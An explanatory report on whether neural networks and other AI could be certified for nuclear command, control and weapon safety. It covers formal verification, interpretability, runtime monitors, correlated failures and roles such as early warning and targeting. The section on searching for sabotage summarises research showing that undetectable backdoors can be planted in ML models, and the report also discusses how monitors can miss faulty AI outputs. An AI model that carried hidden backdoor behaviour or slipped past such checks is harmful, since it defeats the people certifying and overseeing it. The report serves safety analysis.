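ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are physical measurements, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching" as ranges for five numbers. This approach doesn't work for a network that looks for missile launches in images, because nobody can write "this image shows a missile launch" as ranges for thousands of pixels. Better solvers would not fix this, because they would still need a specification to check.

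According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, in most cases there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs that a network will actually meet. Researchers usually substitute small regions around known examples and prove local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same for every input within a distance ε of the example:

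‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(*x*′) = label(*x*)

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that verification research has focused largely on robustness. Proving that a network is robust shows that small disturbances won't change its answer, but not that the answer is correct. A network that answered "no launch" to every image would be perfectly robust, yet it would miss every real launch.

Some tasks are easier to specify than to perform. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives sorting a list as an example, and for ACAS Xu the original lookup table could serve as a reference. Even for ACAS Xu, the engineers could get a property wrong. Katz and colleagues checked a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advisory for a distant, slower aircraft. They found that 35 networks broke the rule, and later judged the behaviour acceptable.

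For images, researchers have two main workarounds. One is to train a second network that generates images from a few variables, then prove something about every setting of those variables. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for a driving network that should turn right "if the input image indicates a RIGHT turn". The image model defines "indicates" mathematically, but the proof covers only images that the model can generate. The other workaround, used in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), is to model the network's errors statistically and verify the system around it. The error rates come from data, so the guarantee has the same limits as testing.

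The terrain matcher is an intermediate case. Distance from the planned course is a number, so a requirement never to validate a position more than, say, 500 metres off course would be precise. Developers would also need a model that turns position, height, season and light into pixels, much of which they could build from survey images. For a launch detector, the same approach would require a model of how any enemy missile might look to a satellite, including missiles designed to look like something else.

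### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. A developer would supply a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier to establish that the system meets the specification within the model. Above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer would have to demonstrate safety to a standard at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure.

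Critics object that nobody can prove that a model of the physical world is accurate. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, take the five input numbers as given. If a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance, two aircraft can collide even though the proofs are correct. An adversary makes the problem worse by looking for situations that the model leaves out.

Supporters can reply that a model of the world doesn't have to be exact. It can use ranges wide enough to contain the real values, and engineers can test it separately from the AI system. They can also add a monitor that switches to a simpler system when the model stops matching reality. Besides, nuclear surety already depends on physical models that nobody has proved. For example, engineers conclude from analysis, not proof, that lightning will not produce the signal pattern that unlocks a stronglink.

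The reply is convincing for lightning and flight dynamics, where the physics is well understood and engineers can run experiments. It is much weaker for recognising an attack, because the model would have to include an enemy's choices and there are no real examples to check it against. A proof would still be useful there because the applicant would have to write down the assumptions, but the certifier would have to judge those assumptions by other means.

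### Proofs about ordinary code

AI can also contribute without being part of the weapon system. A language model can write conventional code together with a proof that the code meets its specification, and a proof checker can then verify every step. The certifier doesn't have to trust the language model, because a wrong proof fails the check.

AI has already helped to write machine-checked proofs. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the theory of rounding described above, and personally audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. A human reviewer still has to read those parts, because a proof can pass the machine check and still prove the wrong statement.

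Published results for software are mixed, though they come from relatively small models. In *ConVer* (2026), language models write contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees, and loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. An automatic checker then uses these to verify the program. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 7 of 11 programs in one set, and the best model on 62% of a harder set of 24.

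The Department of the Air Force says its software requirements generally apply to the product of any technology that automatically translates a design language into an operational format. If the same rules apply to code whether a person or a program wrote it, AI-written C code could in principle be certified on its merits, though this is an inference and not Air Force policy. Reviewers could read the code and trace each function to a requirement, which they can't do with a network's weights.

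A good candidate for proof would be the code that passes on a launch signal only after two distinct human actions. The requirement is short and exact, and a proof could establish that no other sequence of inputs lets the signal through. This is close to what the manual means by "nothing else". The cross-check team would still have to do its own analysis, because the proof would not cover a mistaken requirement or failing hardware. It would cover the compiler only if someone had verified that too. This approach does not help with recognising launches or terrain, because nobody can write down the rules for those tasks.

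### Reading a network's internal workings

Without a specification, a certifier might try to understand how the network reaches its answers. Interpretability research has this aim, and most of it now concerns language models. Single neurons in these models tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model using "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and an auditor can read each one's label, which is based on the inputs that activate it.

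The labels are only as reliable as the imitation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested the imitation on five families of small language models by rewording sentences without changing their meaning. They listed the 20 most active features before and after each change, and calculated the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap across layers was between 37% and 79%, depending on the model and the type of imitation. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average was between 13% and 54%. In one example, rewording a request about growing a pathogen changed the features from the biological sense of "culture" to the workplace sense, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

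Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word piece 21% of the time. But the imitation was also inaccurate, and Ladner and Althoff considered the mismatch in GPT-2's later layers arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

Training the imitation with verification in mind cut the proven limit on its error by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. The paper describes this work as the first formal guarantees for interpreting large language models. The researchers hope eventually to verify a whole model, which solvers can't yet do. Even after the retraining, though, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to survive rewording. That may help an auditor decide where to look, but it is far from the assurance needed for a Critical Signal.

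Smaller networks may be easier to explain. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automatically discover circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, with provable guarantees. Methods that trace circuits in the original model don't yet scale to the largest language models, but a terrain matcher would be far smaller. Explaining how it works could expose a bad shortcut, such as relying on the season when the developer took the pictures. The certifier would still need to know that the explanation held for images outside the sample.

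### Searching for sabotage

Cross-check analysis also requires a search for deliberate sabotage. A reviewer of ordinary code can look for a branch that serves no requirement. Interpretability methods might reveal a suspicious feature in a network, but finding none would not show that the weights are free of sabotage.

Such searches also have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proved that a malicious developer can give a classifier hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. The result applies to any machine-learning model when the inspector can only feed it inputs and observe the outputs. If the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the result covers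 only particular learning algorithms, so it doesn't show that sabotage is undetectable in every neural network.

For those algorithms, the result holds even if the developer must use a prescribed training program and data, and controls only the random choices made during training. A cross-check team therefore could not clear a network just by repeating the developer's run and getting an identical file. A more cautious team could run the training with its own random choices and submit the resulting network for certification, though this would not protect against sabotaged data.

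Proving a property of a network removes the need to search for hidden behaviour that would violate it. Suppose a solver that accounts for rounding proves that a terrain matcher never validates an off-course position for any image its terrain model can produce. Then no hidden behaviour can break that rule for those images, whoever trained the network. The proof would not cover sabotage triggered by something the terrain model leaves out, such as an unusual marking on the ground.

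## What system design can do, and which roles it leaves open

Engineers routinely certify systems with unreliable parts by designing each system so that a failed part can do little harm. The same approach could allow a neural network into a nuclear system without proof that its answers are right, because the certifier would rely mainly on evidence about the surrounding parts.

### Limiting the harm a component can do

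This approach is usually called runtime assurance. A simple, verified monitor checks a complex component that nobody can fully verify. If the component goes outside limits that engineers set in advance, the monitor switches to a simpler system or puts the machine into a safe state. For example, a neural network could fly a drone while a monitor checks its altitude and switches to a conventional autopilot below 100 metres. The certifier would need strong evidence that the monitor works, that it switches in time and that the autopilot can recover the drone, but much less evidence about the network.

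The Department of the Air Force describes a similar design in its software manual (7.3.4). Designers can put a small device between the main processor and a critical function such as prearming. The device checks for a regular "keep alive" message from the processor and disables all critical functions if the message stops for too long. Because the device is simple, designers have less to prove about the reliability of the processor's operating system and drivers. The Air Force considers this a viable approach for prearm consent and authorisation, but its monitoring requirements still apply.

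A keep-alive device detects when software has stopped. A network that mistakes one valley for another is still running, so it would still send the keep-alive message. To catch that mistake, a monitor would need its own way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and nobody can write the specification this requires for images.

In another of the manual's examples, a device converts a prearm signal from one digital form to another (3.2.2). If encryption protects the signal and the device can't interpret it, the device can't meaningfully alter it, so the Air Force considers the device to have no safety impact on the signal. A neural network could in principle do this job. The argument applies only if the encryption is secure and the network has no access to the keys. Designers would also have to make sure the receiver rejects an old, genuine message if the device resends it. A device with software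 written specially for the weapon system should still get the middle level of review (5.1.1.5).

The Air Force also relaxes its rules for navigation data that can only block a launch or release (5.1.1.2.1). The component that supplies the data can skip the middle-level review if the system doesn't use the data for navigation validation and the program office documents its reasoning. The terrain matcher from earlier sections would not qualify, because it is used for validation, but a similar network that could only stop a bomber from releasing a weapon in the wrong place might qualify.

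Giving a network a veto strengthens "never" but weakens "always". Suppose a conventional system and a network must both approve a release, and each independently gives the wrong answer once in 1,000 times. Both will wrongly approve a release once in a million times. But either can wrongly refuse, so an authorised release will fail about once in 500 times. The software criteria do little to prevent this, because the Air Force treats a signal that fails to get through as a reliability problem.

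### When safeguards fail together

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the two channels fail independently. If 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both, the channels will fail together about 0.05 × 0.001 of the time, or once in 20,000. That is 50 times as often, and a third channel vulnerable to the same causes would barely help.

Programs developed separately do not necessarily fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. In a million tests, six programs never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times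 as many as expected if failures were independent. Using several versions can still improve reliability, but a certifier can't calculate the improvement by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

Neural networks could easily have the same problem, since two networks trained on the same images may learn the same bad shortcut. Sensors that use different physics are a better basis for independence. The Air Force may waive the middle-level review of navigation components if the system combines at least two independent sources that use different phenomena, such as inertial navigation and radar (5.1.1.2.2). The software that combines these sources would most likely need cross-check analysis.

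### Where AI might be used

Observers disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command and control. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Participants at a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), thought AI was already in some NC3 components. They may differ partly over what counts as AI, since early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of it. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that integration is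 under way without the safety frameworks to manage it.

The table compares five possible roles. Its second column is an interpretation of the public manual.

| Role | Do the software criteria apply? | What a failure threatens | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch path | Yes, at the strictest level | Mainly "never" | Proof for short conventional programs, mostly tests for networks |
| Routing orders | Yes inside a weapon system, unclear in the wider network | Mainly "always" | Delivery tests, but none under nuclear attack |
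| Early warning | Apparently not | Both, through the President's decision | False-alarm records, but no real attacks |
| Planning and advice | Aircraft mission planning is exempt | Neither, as the rule is written | Good for routes, poor for recommended actions |
| Maintenance | Yes for much test equipment, apparently not for scheduling tools | Mainly "always" | Records of which parts failed |

### The launch path

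There is little dispute that a human should make the launch decision. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make it. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, say states should avoid automated retaliation. They also favour a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force nuclear official, promised in 2025 that the President would always make the decision, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

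Other governments might see it differently. In a paper printed with the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable summary, Austin Long of MIT points to Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system. Once activated, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions were met. Long thinks an AI version could appeal to a leader who fears being killed in a first strike but doesn't trust anyone else with the decision to launch.

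Long also describes a less extreme use, in which AI reassigns missiles during an attack. If one missile failed at launch, the AI would search for another that could cover its target. He places this at the risky end of the spectrum even if a person must authorise the AI to act. The software criteria would apply because they cover software that processes targeting data. A simple monitor could reject any target not on a list the President had approved. That requirement would be precise and provable, but the monitor could not check whether the new assignment was a good one.

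### Routing orders

Major General Ty Neuman, then director of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for an order from the President to the forces. TWZ quotes him as saying that signals in a future network will go "in 100 different directions", and that a human operator won't be able to tell which paths are safe. Hruby and Miller consider AI that improves the reliability of communications relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, though they want more research first. Long agrees that the risk is fairly low and suggests AI could help restore paths that an attack has cut.

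If the encryption holds, the router can't forge an order, but it can still lose one, and the relay argument doesn't cover that failure. The Department of Defense does not appear to publish a measured delivery rate for nuclear orders, so outsiders can't tell how reliable an AI router would have to be to match the present system.

A lost message can also threaten the "never" standard, because some orders tell forces to stop an attack. Software within a weapon system that can block a Safing Command counts as nuclear critical (3.1.6).

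One solution would be to let the router add paths but never remove them. The conventional system would send every order over all its usual paths, and the AI would choose an extra one. If the AI chose badly, the order would still have the same chance of arriving by the usual paths, as long as the extra traffic didn't interfere with them. This would lose some of the benefit Neuman wants, since the order would still travel over paths the AI had classified as compromised.

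Neuman also said a human must be in the loop to make sure the data sent is "exactly right". That person could check the content of an order but, by Neuman's account, could not check the AI's choice of route.

### Early warning

The US relies on infrared and radar data to warn of a missile attack. Computers already do much of the processing, and people interpret the results. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile.

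Software like this sends no Critical Signal, so the surety criteria for software apparently don't cover it. The always/never rule also doesn't cover the worst outcome, in which a false warning leads the President to order a launch, because the weapons would then detonate with proper authorisation.

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system screens 10,000 events a year, raises one false alarm per million events and never misses an attack. It would raise a false alarm about once a century. If the chance of an attack in any year were one in 10,000, the chance that a given alarm was real would be

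0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

so about 99% of alarms would be false.

Requiring a second type of sensor to confirm an alarm before any launch would reduce the risk from false alarms, but much less if the same causes can fool both sensors. Suppose the second sensor always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000. About 91% of the alarms that both sensors report would then be real. But if 5% of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also fooled the second, only about 16% of the alarms reported by both would be real.

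Such shared causes are possible. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, causing a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic tape would reproduce the data expected in an attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

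People can provide this kind of check. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false, as Keating (2026) recalls in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. But people also tend to defer to computers, which researchers call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. The students with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be fully reliable. Trained warning officers may do better than students, but Shanahan expects time pressure and stress to make the bias worse.

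A reviewer who sees only the AI's conclusion provides little independent protection. Lin gives the example of a fully automated chain that ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader is technically a human in the loop, but has no other information with which to judge the recommendation. Giving reviewers the raw sensor data and a channel that doesn't pass through the AI would make their judgement more independent.

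Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in the existing semi-automated system. He may be right, and testers could check by running both systems on the same recorded data and counting the false alarms. They could not measure how often each system would miss an attack this way, and software that filters out false tracks might also filter out a real missile.

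Runtime assurance is of little use for attack warning because there is no safe answer to fall back on. Reporting an attack that isn't happening could start a war, while missing a real one could allow missiles to be destroyed in their silos. Changing the nuclear forces would reduce the danger more. Lin points out that without silo-based missiles, the United States would not face pressure to launch them before they were hit, so a false warning would be less dangerous. He takes no position on whether to eliminate these missiles.

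### Planning and advice

Aircraft mission-planning software does not need nuclear safety design certification (3.1.5.6.2). The Department of the Air Force reasons that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. This works if the operator knows what the target should be. But if the planning software recommends the wrong coordinates and the operator enters them, the weapon system will accept them as an authorised instruction, and certification will not have covered the software that caused the mistake.

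The strength of the evidence depends on the task. Engineers can check an AI-suggested bomber route against a conventional flight model, and planners usually have time to do so. Lin considers target selection much riskier in real time than before a conflict. He also thinks AI is better suited to optimisation than to recommending courses of action, because nobody has a clear way to tell whether such a recommendation was right. Long also considers planning one of the less risky uses. Machine learning already helps analysts process the satellite images used for targeting, and he thinks it may help prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

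Advice to the President is harder to assess. The President already has a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long imagines a tablet replacing it, then gaining links to databases, then suggesting information the President seems to be looking for, and finally recommending actions. Each step could be reasonable, but together they would turn a reference book into a source of advice. To prevent this kind of gradual change, the Federation of American Scientists proposes requiring new tests and approval before a support tool takes on a more sensitive function.

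Military leaders mainly want speed. General Anthony Cotton, who then headed US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), said in 2024 that he wanted to offer the President options within minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also said AI must never make the decisions. A panellist at the 2026 roundtable argued that slowness can be useful because it leaves time for diplomacy. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, is more concerned that leaders may not know AI has shaped their information. Errors could spread from an intelligence tool with no formal connection to nuclear command, so he wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

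### Maintenance and security

Predictive maintenance (replacing parts just before they would fail) has the widest support. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force recommends it, and Lin cites it as a use where mistakes may cause only minor inconvenience. Companies already do similar work, and engineers can compare each prediction with what happened to the part.

Some maintenance software is more sensitive. Test equipment that could wrongly pass a damaged part of the safing system should get the middle-level review (5.1.1.3.5), because a false pass could leave the crew with a weapon they can't make safe. Long also suggests using AI agents for routine updates of software and cryptographic keys, and considers the added risk modest or negligible. That may be too optimistic, because the encrypted relay is safe only while the keys are secure. The manual also requires the middle-level review for software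 that loads critical code, unless the system has protections such as encryption or digital signatures (5.1.1.7).

AI could also strengthen human control by helping to guard the weapons. Lin suggests using it to recognise people by their gait, or to flag concerns about staff for a person to assess. Under the Air Force's rules, the type of review depends on whether a person is involved. A component that contributes to security with human interaction gets the middle-level review, while one solely responsible for security gets cross-check analysis, unless the National Security Agency or another approved agency has certified it (5.1.1.4, 5.1.2.4).

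### What Congress has required

US law addresses human control more than reliability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* quotes section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, a statement of policy. The section states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. It doesn't specify how accurate a warning system must be or how to test the advice a President receives.

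The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 goes further. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It doesn't include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. Cooper and Burke reported in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), that the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate committee had approved its own. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits on military AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

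The Senate draft also sets testing criteria for autonomous weapons and military AI generally. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries and are robust enough to "minimize failures". The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply some of the missing evidence. But "minimize" sets no numerical limit, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

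The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes testing AI systems together with their operators, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on both. This would provide evidence about automation bias that testing the AI alone could not, but the memo doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.
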